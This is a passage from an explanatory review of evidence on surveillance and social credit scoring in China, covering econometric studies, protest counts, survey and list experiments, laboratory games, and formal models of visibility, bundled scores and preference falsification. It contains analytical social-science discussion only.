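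Xu used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in counties that got the system with the change over the same period in counties that did not have it yet. This removes the effects of national trends and permanent differences between counties, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the system. Their trends were almost identical before the cameras arrived, which supports the assumption.

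After the first phase, spending on local police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in the early counties, depending on the statistical model. After the second, pilot counties had an average of about 0.1 more recorded political prisoners a year, almost doubling the usual 0.13. That comes to about 60 more people a year across all the pilot counties, though the database relies on human rights groups and must miss many cases. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

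Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties that finished the first phase early, though it did not necessarily fall. The shortfall in social spending was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending, which suggests that counties did not simply move money from welfare to the police. Xu concludes that giving a dictatorship better information makes citizens worse off. That would include people who never opposed the government, since it would no longer need to buy their support.

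This part of the argument has weaker support than the part about arrests. Pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than the comparison would predict, but there was no clear difference in the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren. Xu also uses grain output as a measure of public goods, because local governments support farming, and finds that it was nearly 5 per cent lower. But grain output would also fall in a county that was losing farmland to new housing, and such a county might well be an attractive place to pilot street cameras.

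The first phase has a similar problem. Xu identified the early finishers from a list of police bureaus that the ministry had praised for completing the project well. A bureau that is good at pleasing the ministry may also be good at getting a bigger budget.

### Cameras and crime

Cameras can also protect people, and safer streets may justify some of the compliance that cameras produce. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the installation of cameras in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019 in *Keeping an eye on the villain*. Cities with a crime problem may buy more cameras, so directly comparing cameras and crime across cities would be misleading, as it would be for police AI and unrest. The researchers instead used the fact that cities near camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras, whatever their crime rate.

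Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks. The fall was larger for crimes committed in public view, as one would expect if the cameras caused it. Residents of these cities also felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours. Ma and colleagues estimate that preventing one crime costs about $6,373, which they call highly cost-effective.

The main doubt is that cities that make electronics may differ from other cities in wealth, jobs or the age of their residents, and crime might have fallen faster there even without cameras. A price of $6,373 is also cheap for preventing a serious assault but expensive for preventing a bicycle theft. The figure does not appear to include any cost for lawful protests or conversations that people gave up because they felt watched.

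The finding on satisfaction suggests that fear is not the only reason people comply under camera surveillance. Some of the approval is probably sincere, because people like being safe, but some may be preference falsification, which would be most likely where surveillance is heaviest.

### Whether compliance lasts

The increase in arrests that Xu found had disappeared by 2017, when the pilot counties and the others had about the same number of political prisoners, so Xu claims only that the effect lasted at least four years. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. The gap may also have closed because the comparison counties came under surveillance too. The ministry meant the pilots to show other counties what the cameras could do, and those counties then installed their own.

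The most direct evidence on persistence comes from *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), published in *Political Psychology* in August 2026. Chen and Zhan studied routine compliance by ordinary people, whereas Xu had studied activists. They combined fieldwork in China with two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with two national social surveys. New surveillance significantly increased compliance, but the effect faded, and strengthening the surveillance did not sustain it.

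Chen and Zhan attribute the early rise to people controlling their own behaviour and watching each other's. They attribute the decline to people getting used to the cameras and revising, from experience, what they expect to happen if they disobey.

The overlap with national surveys is a strength because the surveys were not designed to evaluate the pilots, so respondents had no particular reason to connect the questions with the cameras. To establish the first result, that compliance rises when surveillance arrives, researchers need only a fair comparison between pilot areas and similar places without a pilot. Even this comparison may not be fair, because officials choose where to run pilots and may prefer places that are already orderly.

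The fading is harder to establish, because other things change as a surveillance system gets older. If the comparison areas install cameras too, the gap in compliance will narrow even if people in the pilot areas comply as much as before. If the two projects used different technology or covered different kinds of place, a difference between them could look like a change over time. Unless the same people answered both surveys, the study compares different groups rather than following individuals as they get used to being watched.

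The result for strengthened surveillance helps with the first of these problems. An area that upgrades its system should move ahead of its neighbours again, and if people still responded as strongly as before, compliance should have jumped again too. Instead, the initial surge did not hold, which fits habituation better than neighbours catching up.

Surveys also rely on what people tell an interviewer. Someone who has just noticed a new camera outside their house might exaggerate how obedient they are, then answer more honestly a few years later without having changed their behaviour. Official records of fines or unpaid charges would be a useful check, although better cameras would also lead the authorities to record more offences.

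Other evidence makes habituation plausible. *Privacy cynicism and diminishing utility of state surveillance* (2024) examined what happened when the Chinese platform Weibo began displaying users' locations, and its title suggests a similar decline. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) draws on interviews with North Korean defectors in China, who have far more to fear than most people. Six had gradually relaxed their precautions because nothing bad had happened, although they understood the surveillance no better than before. One had posted nothing and added no contacts online for two years, then "just got less scared as time went on". Such interviews leave out people who were caught after relaxing their precautions.

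If this explanation is right, the fading depends on weak enforcement. People relax because they break a rule, or see others break it, and no penalty follows. Under full enforcement, they would learn that penalties do follow. Chen and Zhan's result is therefore reassuring about cameras with patchy follow-up, which most places have had so far, but much less so about a system that sends out fines as reliably as it records offences.

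A comparison that did not involve AI suggests that some effects of surveillance persist. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism and related subjects before and after the news. Traffic fell immediately, and its longer-term trend turned downward. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a paper that models when people silence themselves, cites the drop as an example of a chilling effect.

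Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, and the readers faced no new penalty. They had only learned that someone might be watching. The main weakness is that everyone heard the news at the same time, so Penney had no unaffected readers for comparison, and public interest in terrorism may have been declining anyway. His data also end in 2014, so they cannot show whether readers eventually got used to the possibility of being watched, as Chen and Zhan's respondents seem to have done.

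The other comparison covers a much longer period. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on a huge network of informers, with many more per head in some counties than in others. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch linked each county's informer density to later surveys and economic data. To make the comparison fairer, they concentrated on neighbouring counties under different Stasi regional offices, which recruited informers at different rates.

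Long after German reunification in 1990, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers and institutions less. They also earned less, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. Neighbouring counties are similar but not identical. The study's main weakness is that the regional offices belonged to administrative districts that may have differed in other ways.

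East Germany's informers left lasting distrust, but they did not make the population believe in the party's values. Nor did they save the party in 1989, when huge crowds protested. This counts against the idea that surveillance alone can permanently fix what people believe, although the regime lasted only four decades.

Cameras may damage trust less than informers do, because people don't have to wonder which friend is reporting on them. In a survey experiment with Chinese students, Xu (2023) found that digital and in-person surveillance both deterred political participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to undermine trust between people or the legitimacy of the regime. If that holds outside a survey, a government could use digital surveillance to get obedience with less of the social damage that the Stasi's methods caused.

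Even the Stasi study, which covers the longest period, spans only a few decades. All the police forces studied relied on human officers to make arrests. The studies therefore can't show how people would behave under a fully automated force, or whether their grandchildren would still obey it.

### Why recorded protest can rise anyway

If police AI suppresses unrest, one might expect protest in China to have declined as the cameras spread. The best-known count of protests is the China Dissent Monitor, run by Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy. It collects cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. *China Dissent Monitor 2025* gives the annual totals, and *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reports the third-quarter figures.

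| Period | Recorded events | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,704 | |
| 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

Recorded dissent rose steeply in 2025, so Carrozza and colleagues could write in June 2026 that it had continued to rise. The more recent figures are much lower, and Freedom House thinks censorship probably accounts for much of the difference. On 12 February 2026, China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that this campaign halved the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, between March and June, compared with the year before it began.

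If the count moves in line with the posts, halving the posts could by itself produce a 45 per cent fall in the count. So the 2026 figures do not show whether protest declined or kept rising. The earlier totals were also incomplete. According to Tibetan Review, Kevin Slaten, who leads the research, said that the real number of protests is "much higher than what we capture" and that nobody knows how many times higher.

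Even a perfect count of protests could rise while surveillance was preventing others. Suppose that a province's economic troubles would lead to 100 protests one year and 160 the next, but new cameras prevent 40 of those in the second year. The count would still rise from 100 to 120. Beraja and colleagues try to estimate the 40 prevented protests, whereas the Monitor tries to count the 120 that took place, so both results can be right.

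China's economic troubles got worse. About 85 per cent of the incidents in the Monitor since 2022 concern economic grievances. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, protests over unpaid wages were 60 per cent more common than a year earlier. Newtalk reports that protests over land seizures and forced relocation increased roughly fivefold between 2023 and 2025. According to Freedom House, homeowners, many of them angry about building managers' fees, led 36 per cent of all recorded events in the second quarter of 2026, their highest share yet.

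Face recognition is also of little use against many of these protesters, because they are not trying to hide. In October 2026 nine construction workers climbed onto the roof of an apartment block in Shantou, Guangdong province, to demand unpaid wages. They wanted to be seen, and their employer presumably knew who they were. Someone organising a demonstration against the party has much more to lose from being identified.

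Surveillance may even lead to more protests. If Xu is right that it lets local governments neglect welfare, it leaves more people with grievances. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that people who know they are watched and censored may lose trust in the authorities, and research has linked lower trust to more protest. Neither effect has been measured well enough to tell whether it outweighs the deterrence.

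The number of wage protests could therefore grow even as political protests declined sharply. Political protests matter more for the concern about enforced values because dissidents want to change the rules, whereas an unpaid builder usually wants an employer to obey the existing ones. The Monitor may also be least complete for the most sensitive cases. In a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests in the second half of 2025, two-thirds had disappeared by the time Freedom House checked, and deletion rates were highest for posts about petitioners, Beijing, Xinjiang and police violence.

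## Surveys and controlled experiments on watched and scored people

Protest counts leave out people who stay at home. To learn what these people think about being watched and scored, researchers have to survey them or observe how they react in experiments.

### Approval of social credit

Between February and April 2018, Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65. As she reports in MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*, 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Half of all respondents approved strongly.

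Most respondents probably had Sesame Credit in mind, since more than 80 per cent used a commercial score and only 7 per cent thought they belonged to a local government scheme. Judging by Kostka's figures, roughly a third of that 7 per cent were mistaken, because they lived in places that had no scheme. The 80 per cent approval rate therefore largely reflects views of voluntary scores, which offered perks such as faster hotel check-in and rentals without a deposit. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved most, and Kostka thinks this is because they got most of the perks. People she interviewed were not very worried about surveillance, since many assumed that the security services could already get their data.

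Chuncheng Liu, one of the sociologists who studied Meritown, also found high support for social credit in a later survey of urban adults. According to SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, Communist Party members were less supportive, perhaps because they face extra scrutiny without the power to avoid it. That explanation fits Meritown, where officials used the score to discipline government employees.

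Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao suspected that many people approved of social credit because they had heard only about its benefits. In 2019 they tested this on 750 students at three Chinese universities, in an experiment described in SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*. Some students read about social credit punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, some about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, and some about both. Support averaged 7.5 out of 10. Reading about the punished critic lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points, and reading about the drunk driver did not raise it.

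The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media. The researchers also read 646 state media reports on social credit and found that 2.8 per cent were negative. Only one report mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence.

Censorship therefore explains some of the support, but a fall of 0.9 points would still leave the average well above the middle of the scale. Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China’s social credit system*, ran a similar experiment with 1,600 people. Western-style coverage lowered support only if the system monitored social rather than financial behaviour.

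### How a list experiment works

An approving answer is hard to interpret where criticism is risky. A Chinese respondent can't be certain who will see the questionnaire, so someone who ticks "approve" may be sincere or hiding a different opinion. According to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, researchers use list experiments when they expect untruthful answers to a direct question.

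Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I exercise every week". The second sees the same three plus "I support the Communist Party". Everyone reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second averages 2.2, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.6, so about 60 per cent support the party. Nobody can tell from an answer of "two" whether the person who gave it supports the party.

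The protection is incomplete. A person who answers "none" to the longer list reveals that they don't support the party, so a cautious opponent might say "one" instead. The method is also imprecise. With a typical spread of answers, the estimate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with about 3 points for asking the same 1,000 people directly.

Two list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* put support for the party at between 50 and 70 per cent, although more than 90 per cent of people expressed support when asked directly. The experiments also suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) estimated that self-censorship inflates measures of support by 16 to 22 percentage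 points. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) also found exaggeration, but confirmed that a majority trusts the central government.

These experiments asked about the party and the government, not social credit, so we can't subtract 20 points from Kostka's 80 per cent. People may feel freer to criticise a scoring app than the party. Her comparisons between groups also look less reliable. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and wealthy urban people were among those who gave Kostka the most favourable answers. Lü and Yang, who studied political trust in China, warn that it is hard to predict which way such distortions will skew a comparison.

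A randomised experiment is less vulnerable to cautious answers, because caution that inflates every group's answers equally cancels out when the groups are compared. But students who had just read about the government punishing a critic had an extra reason to be careful. They may have inflated their answers more than the other students did, in which case their true support fell by more than 0.9 points.

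### Informers and online monitoring in a dormitory dispute

In Xu's March 2019 experiment with 539 students at two universities in northern and western China, digital surveillance damaged trust less than in-person surveillance did. Xu explains in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* that survey staff used paper questionnaires because people might have censored themselves if they had answered questions about digital surveillance online.

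The students read about a university that moved residents from a new dormitory to a worse one and refused to refund the difference in price. The residents were discussing a petition to the Ministry of Education, and anyone who joined risked interrogation and a demerit on their record. Some students then read that the university was using informers, and others read that it was monitoring people digitally. A comparison group read that the university did not know who was taking part.

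Most of the students answered the same questions before and after this news. The table gives the effect of each kind of surveillance on their answers, relative to the comparison group.

| Question | Average answer | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other residents (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No clear change |
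| Share of residents expected to join | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Own willingness to complain online (1–4) | 2.3 | No clear change | −0.28 |

Xu's analysis suggests that digital surveillance deterred students from protesting mainly by making them expect fewer others to join. If so, a government could prevent a protest by convincing people that everyone else is afraid, even if its technology works badly. Jangravi thought Iran was doing much the same with face recognition. Digital surveillance also made students less willing to express discontent online, but no less willing to express it to fellow students in person.

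The comparison may make the machines look more acceptable than they are, because the informers in the story betrayed other students for personal gain, and readers may have objected to the betrayal more than to a human observer. Most students also spent only about five minutes on the survey, and none of them risked losing a real dormitory.

Xu found a similar pattern outside the experiment. A national survey was under way in August 2015 when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and the authorities sharply increased online censorship. Internet users interviewed in the following two weeks were less likely than those interviewed just before to think that the law protected public criticism of the government, and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. The shift was larger in provinces with more surveillance pilots, which supports Xu's explanation over the possibility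 that the disaster itself made people more cynical. These questions measured what people thought they could safely do, which can change in a week without any change in their values.

### From street cameras to phones

Chen and Zhan, who found that compliance fades after new surveillance arrives, have also studied which kinds of surveillance people accept. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), they ran the same experiment in spring 2023 on two online panels of 1,049 and 1,084 respondents, most of them under 40.

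All respondents read that cameras help catch criminals and that health codes helped control the pandemic. One group also read that the state collects data on citizens' daily lives. A second group read instead that the state uses these tools against dissent, as when officials in Henan used health codes to keep people from withdrawing their money. A third group read both warnings. Respondents then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

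| Measure | Average support | Fall after both warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking a phone's location | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

The kind of surveillance affected support much more than the warnings did. Support was more than a point lower for phone analysis than for street cameras, while the two warnings together lowered support for any one measure by at most about a third of a point. These results suggest that Chinese people do care about privacy, at least on their phones. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) also questions the assumption, often made in Western discussions, that they care less about it.

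Much of the support for street cameras is probably sincere. People who worried about their personal safety were keener on cameras but less keen on phone analysis. Liang, Liu and colleagues found in *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* that local residents felt safer where police had spent more on cameras, but migrants did not.

Chen and Zhan looked for self-censorship by comparing how often respondents answered "don't know" to political questions and to harmless ones. Their results held after they adjusted for this, but the check would miss anyone who gave a false answer instead of avoiding the question. Only about half of those who started the questionnaire finished it, and those who gave up may have been more nervous. Chen and Zhan call the drop in support for phone monitoring a "resistance threshold", but people who oppose monitoring in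 an anonymous survey wouldn't necessarily resist it.

### Games with a social score

Laboratory games show what people do with small amounts of real money or credits. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others put in.

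In *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, Genevsky (2025) had 1,116 online participants play this game in groups of four. He told players that their score of A, B or C reflected their finances, status and moral behaviour, but he assigned the scores at random. People contributed less when they could see scores. Those with an A gave the least, and they cut their contributions most sharply when their partners had low scores.

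Genevsky then had 773 students play a trust game. One player sends credits to a partner, the experimenter triples them, and the partner decides how many to return. Showing scores lowered the average amount sent by only 0.17 credits out of ten, and some of that drop may have come from practice, because everyone played the round without scores first. The partner's score made a far bigger difference to how much students sent. Students also returned less to low scorers than to high scorers who had sent them the same amount. In a third study, players with low scores gained less credit for being generous than players with high scores.

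In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags scored people on how they played repeated trust games. The 148 participants in Munich, most of them students, played in groups of four. A sender could pass on up to ten units, which the experimenters doubled. The system deducted points from partners who kept more than a fair share and converted each partner's total into a grade from A to E, which senders could look up. Players in some groups could see their own points and the cut-offs for each grade, while those in others saw only the grade. A comparison group had no scores, only reminders to be fair.

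| Version | Average sent (out of 10) | Share returned | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders only | 6.41 | 52% | 13.14 |
| Grade only | 6.41 | 59% | 13.42 |
| Grade, points and cut-offs | 7.92 | 67% | 14.95 |

Scoring made people more trustworthy, and the more open version also made them more trusting and better off. But senders in the more open version treated partners with low grades more harshly. They gave a partner with a C about 6.7 units less than a partner with an A, compared with 3.5 units less when players saw only grades.

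The two studies had different results on cooperation because their scores measured different things. Genevsky's players could not improve their scores by behaving well, and the scores did not predict how a partner would play. Loefflad and colleagues scored exactly the behaviour that senders cared about. A score like Meritown's falls between the two, since a neighbour could learn a little from it about someone's honesty, but it would also reflect whether that person had filed a petition.

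Both studies found discrimination against low scorers, even when the scores were meaningless. In a national online survey in China described by SCCEI, 62 per cent of respondents said they would look at a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. An authority that mixed political obedience into a useful score might therefore get ordinary people to do some of the punishing, as the economist Jean Tirole has predicted.

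### After the scoring stops

Neither laboratory study tested how people would behave once the scores were removed. Players who had learned to return 67 per cent might have kept doing so out of habit or gone back to 52 per cent in the next round.

*Endogenous AI-tocracy* (2023), an experiment registered in the AEA RCT Registry, could help answer this. Its 160 participants vote on whether to adopt an AI-generated score, play a public goods game, and vote again halfway through. One randomly chosen member's vote decides for the group. Some groups would therefore drop the score by chance while others with the same mix of votes kept it, allowing a fair comparison. The registry entry gives the design but no results.

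Even that experiment would cover only about an hour. Random assignment gives good evidence that people become more cautious after learning that someone is watching, and that their support falls after learning about repression, but the survey experiments measured both effects within minutes. Researchers could contact the same people again months later. Chen and Zhan call for such studies because opposition might harden over time or give way to resignation.

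Lasting belief is even harder to study, because people enter an experiment with views formed over decades of school, news and conversation. SCCEI reports that people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more, but people partly choose their news, so their existing views could explain the difference. A better test would compare adults who grew up with a social score with similar adults who did not. Children who started school in Rongcheng when its scheme began in 2014 are only now reaching adulthood, and the city dropped the penalties while they were still at school.

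## Mathematical models of scoring, visibility and dissent

An hour-long experiment cannot show how a lifetime of being watched would affect people, so economists and political scientists have tried to reason about longer periods with mathematical models. They make assumptions about what people want and know, then work out how such people would behave. A model makes clear which assumptions a prediction depends on, but it is not evidence that real people behave this way. Four models with different assumptions lead to different conclusions about whether enforced conformity would last.

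### Visibility and outdated rules

Most people care what their neighbours think, so publicity is a way to make them behave well, and a public list costs far less than a prison. In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) asked why a government that wanted only the best for its citizens should not use as much publicity as possible.

Their main answer is that the government also has to find out what its citizens value. Values change, as views of divorce have, and the rules should change with them. A government learns about such changes partly by watching what people do. If everyone considers what the neighbours will think before acting, the government cannot tell whether people keep a rule because they believe in it or because they fear disapproval. A rule that most people no longer privately support may still look popular, so the government leaves it in place.

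In the model, a ruler first chooses a number x, which sets how visible people's conduct will be. Each citizen then decides how much to contribute to a public good, whether in money, effort or compliance with a social norm. The ruler sees the average contribution, receives separate information about what the public good is worth, and decides how much to invest in it herself. The same reasoning applies if she is choosing a law or a tax instead.

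Citizens differ in their public spirit (v), their opinion of how worthwhile the conduct is (θ) and their concern for reputation (μ), and nobody can observe these traits directly. In equilibrium, when everyone does the best they can given what the others do, citizen i contributes

aᵢ = vᵢ + ρθᵢ + (1 − ρ)θ̄ + xξμᵢ

Here θ̄ is everyone's initial belief about the conduct's worth, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how far citizens trust their own opinion over that common belief. The symbol ξ stands for how much better other people think of someone for each extra unit contributed. The last term is the part of the contribution that citizens make for their audience, and it grows with visibility. Averaging over the population removes individual differences, but the ruler still doesn't know what society now values or how much it now cares about reputation.

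A simplified version, which is not in the paper, shows how quickly visibility hides values. Set ρ and ξ to 1 and leave out the constants:

average conduct = values + x × image concern

If values and image concern change independently from one period to the next, each with a variance of 1, then the variance of average conduct is 1 + x², and values account for 1/(1 + x²) of it. The last column shows how far a sensible ruler would conclude that support for an old ban had fallen if compliance fell by two units because people had stopped believing in the ban.

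| Visibility (x) | Share of variation that reflects values | Ruler's estimate of the fall in support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When visibility is high, the ruler attributes nearly all of the fall to people caring less about their reputations. She therefore has little reason to lift the ban, even though her reasoning is sound and she would lift it if she knew how people felt.

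Ali and Bénabou give two further reasons for restraint, even though publicity uses none of the ruler's resources in their model. Beyond a certain point, the effort people make to look good burdens them more than it benefits everyone else. Publicity also produces bursts of effort unrelated to need, because concern for reputation rises and falls unpredictably. If that concern has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, this variation alone should lead the ruler to choose a fifth less visibility than she would if the concern were constant. She should choose even less once she accounts for the information she loses.

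In an earlier version of the paper, Ali and Bénabou (2016) concluded that a fast-changing society should generally have more privacy than a static one. In the simplified version, when there is no visibility, the ruler can read people's values exactly, however fast those values change. When x rises to 1, the variance she cannot explain rises to 0.5 in a society where values have a variance of 1, and to 0.8 in a faster-changing society where they have a variance of 4. She therefore loses more knowledge in the faster-changing society from the same amount of publicity.

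The result does not always hold, because changing values can also increase the need for publicity. When values change a lot, citizens rely more on their own opinion of what is worthwhile, so a contribution reveals less about the contributor's public spirit and earns less esteem. A ruler then needs more publicity to get the same effort. If she could find out afterwards how much people had cared about their reputations, this would be the only effect, and faster change would call for less privacy.

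The result therefore depends on the ruler not knowing how strongly people respond to being watched. If she knew, she could subtract that effect and infer their values from the remainder. Ali and Bénabou think that fines are easier to allow for than shame, because a government can estimate how people respond to a given fine. Automated penalties might then hide people's values less than public shaming does. But contributions in the model can rise without limit, whereas compliance with a parking rule cannot exceed 100 per cent. Under full enforcement, compliance would stay close to that limit whatever people thought of the rule, so even a ruler who knew exactly how they respond to penalties could not infer their views from it.

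The ruler could still learn people's views from polls and similar sources, which the model allows for. The better this information is, the less harm visibility does. Secret ballots would help for the same reason. Polls help less where people also hide their views from pollsters, as the list experiments suggest many Chinese citizens do. The problem disappears for a few acts, because the ruler wants to deter them as far as possible whatever else she learns. Ali and Bénabou suggest heinous murders may be an example.

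Their argument holds even if people do not become more alike. When citizens differ in how much they care about reputation, greater visibility makes their conduct more varied, because those who care most respond most. A society could therefore look diverse while its government knew very little about what people valued.

### A score that mixes honesty with loyalty

The ruler in the first model wants to learn from her citizens. In *Digital dystopia*, Tirole (2021) considers a ruler who also wants their obedience, and asks how much of it she could get without prisons. He calls the paper "(social) science fiction" because he does not think governments or platforms have yet used data this way on a large scale.

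Suppose people want to know whether a stranger is honest but don't care about the stranger's politics. The government publishes a pass-or-fail score, and to pass, a person must both treat others well and follow the official line. People pay attention to the score because it partly reflects honesty. But they cannot tell whether someone failed for cheating or for dissent, so a dissenter looks like a possible cheat. Tirole calls this bundling. Meritown's points total was a bundled score, since it fell for petitioning as well as for ordinary offences.

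In symbols, a is 1 if a person treats others well and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the person complies politically and 0 if not. The person's payoff is

(ve − c)a − θb + νv̂

A person who treats others well loses c and gives them a benefit e, and v is how much the person cares about that benefit. The symbol θ now stands for how much the person dislikes complying. The weight ν is how much a reputation among strangers matters, and v̂ is the strangers' estimate of v.

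If the government publishes a and b separately, strangers ignore b, and only people who don't mind complying do so. With a single score, someone who dislikes complying will still comply and behave well if

ve − c + ν(v̂₁ − v̂₀) ≥ θ

where v̂₁ is the reputation of people who pass and v̂₀ that of people who fail. The gap between the two, which normally rewards honesty, now has to cover the dislike of complying as well.

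In a simple example of how this works, a town has 100 traders whose honesty cannot change. Eighty are honest, including 20 dissidents, and the other 20 cheat. A trader gets 10 points if customers are certain the trader is honest, and 5 if they think there is a 50 per cent chance.

With separate ratings, customers can see that the dissidents are honest, so the dissidents lose nothing by dissenting. With a single score, 20 cheats and 20 honest dissidents fail, so an honest dissident who fails loses 5 points. Ten of the dissidents dislike complying by only 3 points, so they comply. Those who fail are now 20 cheats and 10 dissidents, so customers think a failing trader is twice as likely to be a cheat as not, and the loss from failing rises to 6.7 points. The other ten dissidents dislike complying by 9 points and still refuse, but if they had disliked it by 6, the first ten complying would have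 led them to comply too.

Now suppose 60 of the 80 honest traders are dissidents. Only a quarter of those who fail are cheats, and failing loses a trader 2.5 points. A dissident whose dislike of complying is worth 3 points would not comply alone. If 30 such dissidents complied together, the loss from failing would rise to 4 points, and none of the 30 would gain by going back. Whether they comply would therefore depend on whether they expect the others to.

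This is why Tirole finds that bundling works best on a docile population. Where dissent is common, people can plausibly blame it for their low scores. Bundling also needs a society of weak ties, in which people mostly deal with strangers. A customer who has bought from the same trader for ten years doesn't need a score to know whether the trader is honest.

The government must also be the only source of scores. A private company with the same records would leave out politics, because its customers want to know only about honesty, and everyone would use its ratings instead. The government also has to publish its formula and stick to it. If officials could mark down critics as they pleased, the score would be a poor measure of honesty and people would stop using it. So meeting the usual demand for a transparent algorithm would not help dissidents much here.

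In the full model, people choose whether to be honest, and combining honesty and political compliance in one score makes them choose honesty less often. A dissident who will get a bad score anyway loses the reputational reason to treat customers well. In a version where honesty and compliance vary by degree and are unrelated, the score that maximizes obedience halves the extra good conduct motivated by reputation. That score works best when people differ a lot in honesty and little in their politics. A ruler who cared mainly about her citizens' welfare would therefore keep honesty and compliance separate, and only a sufficiently autocratic one would combine them.

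Even so, a bundled score can be popular. If strangers would otherwise have no score and no reason to trust one another, everyone may be better off with it, including people who dislike complying. That would be one reason for caution about the high approval that surveys in China have found. Respondents may be comparing social credit with a market full of cheats and no ratings, even though a score that left politics out would serve them better.

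Private companies can use this method too. Tirole notes that the travel site Booking.com ranks hotels partly by whether they pay their commission on time, which matters much more to Booking.com than to a guest choosing a room. A democratic majority could use the same method against a minority whose way of life it disliked.

### Counting a person's friends

A government can go further and fail anyone who associates with a dissenter. Tirole models this as guilt by association. In his model, people first decide whether to comply politically, and others can see their choice. They then decide whom to associate with, and both sides must agree to a friendship. A person passes only by complying, treating others well and having no dissenting friends.

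Where ties are weak, the population divides into three groups. Model citizens do everything required and drop their dissenting friends to protect their scores. Dissenters accept a low score and associate with anyone willing to associate with them. Compliers behave badly towards others and also get a low score, but they obey politically so that model citizens won't shun them. Model citizens' efforts to protect their own scores therefore keep compliers obedient, without any government threat beyond the low score compliers already have.

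Let m be the share of model citizens, f the value of being able to associate with everyone, and e the value of being treated well. Compared with a complier, a dissenter loses m(f + e). Someone who has given up on a good score will therefore still comply if

m(f + e) ≥ θ

If f is 4, e is 2 and half the population are model citizens, everyone whose dislike of complying is 3 points or less will comply. If only a tenth are model citizens, the limit falls to 0.6 points. If there are none, nobody in this group has a reason to comply, because nobody will shun them.

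When friendships are valuable, the same society can therefore settle into either of two states. Everyone may comply because everyone else does, or everyone may dissent because nobody is left to punish it, in which case the policy fails completely. As with bundling, a docile population makes universal compliance more likely.

Guilt by association also fails in a society made up only of strong ties, where friends judge one another from experience and ignore the score. But most people have both close friends and a reputation among strangers, and Tirole shows that a model citizen may then drop even a close friend to keep a good score, ending a friendship that both people valued. He expects that dissenters might eventually regroup into communities of outcasts. These communities would presumably have strong ties, making them harder to control with scores but easier to find.

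Tirole's model covers a single round of choices, so it cannot show what happens over decades. He leaves for later research the possibility that governments might gradually redesign scores to demand more obedience. If they did, democratic opposition would become harder and harder to organise, and most regime changes would then have to start from within the regime.

### Protest thresholds and sudden collapse

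Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses cases like the fall of the Shah of Iran to argue that preference falsification can make a hated government look unshakeable to everyone, including the people who hate it. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. The Shah fled in January 1979.

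In Kuran's model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition, weighing reputation and integrity in the choice. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for being known to support a side, which become more favourable as that side gains supporters. Integrity concerns the discomfort of professing a view one does not hold. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person among millions hardly matters.

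Let S be the share of the public that a person expects to support the opposition, and let x now be the person's private view, from 0 for a complete loyalist to 1 for a complete opponent. The two choices are worth

f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) for supporting the government

F(S) + N(x) for supporting the opposition

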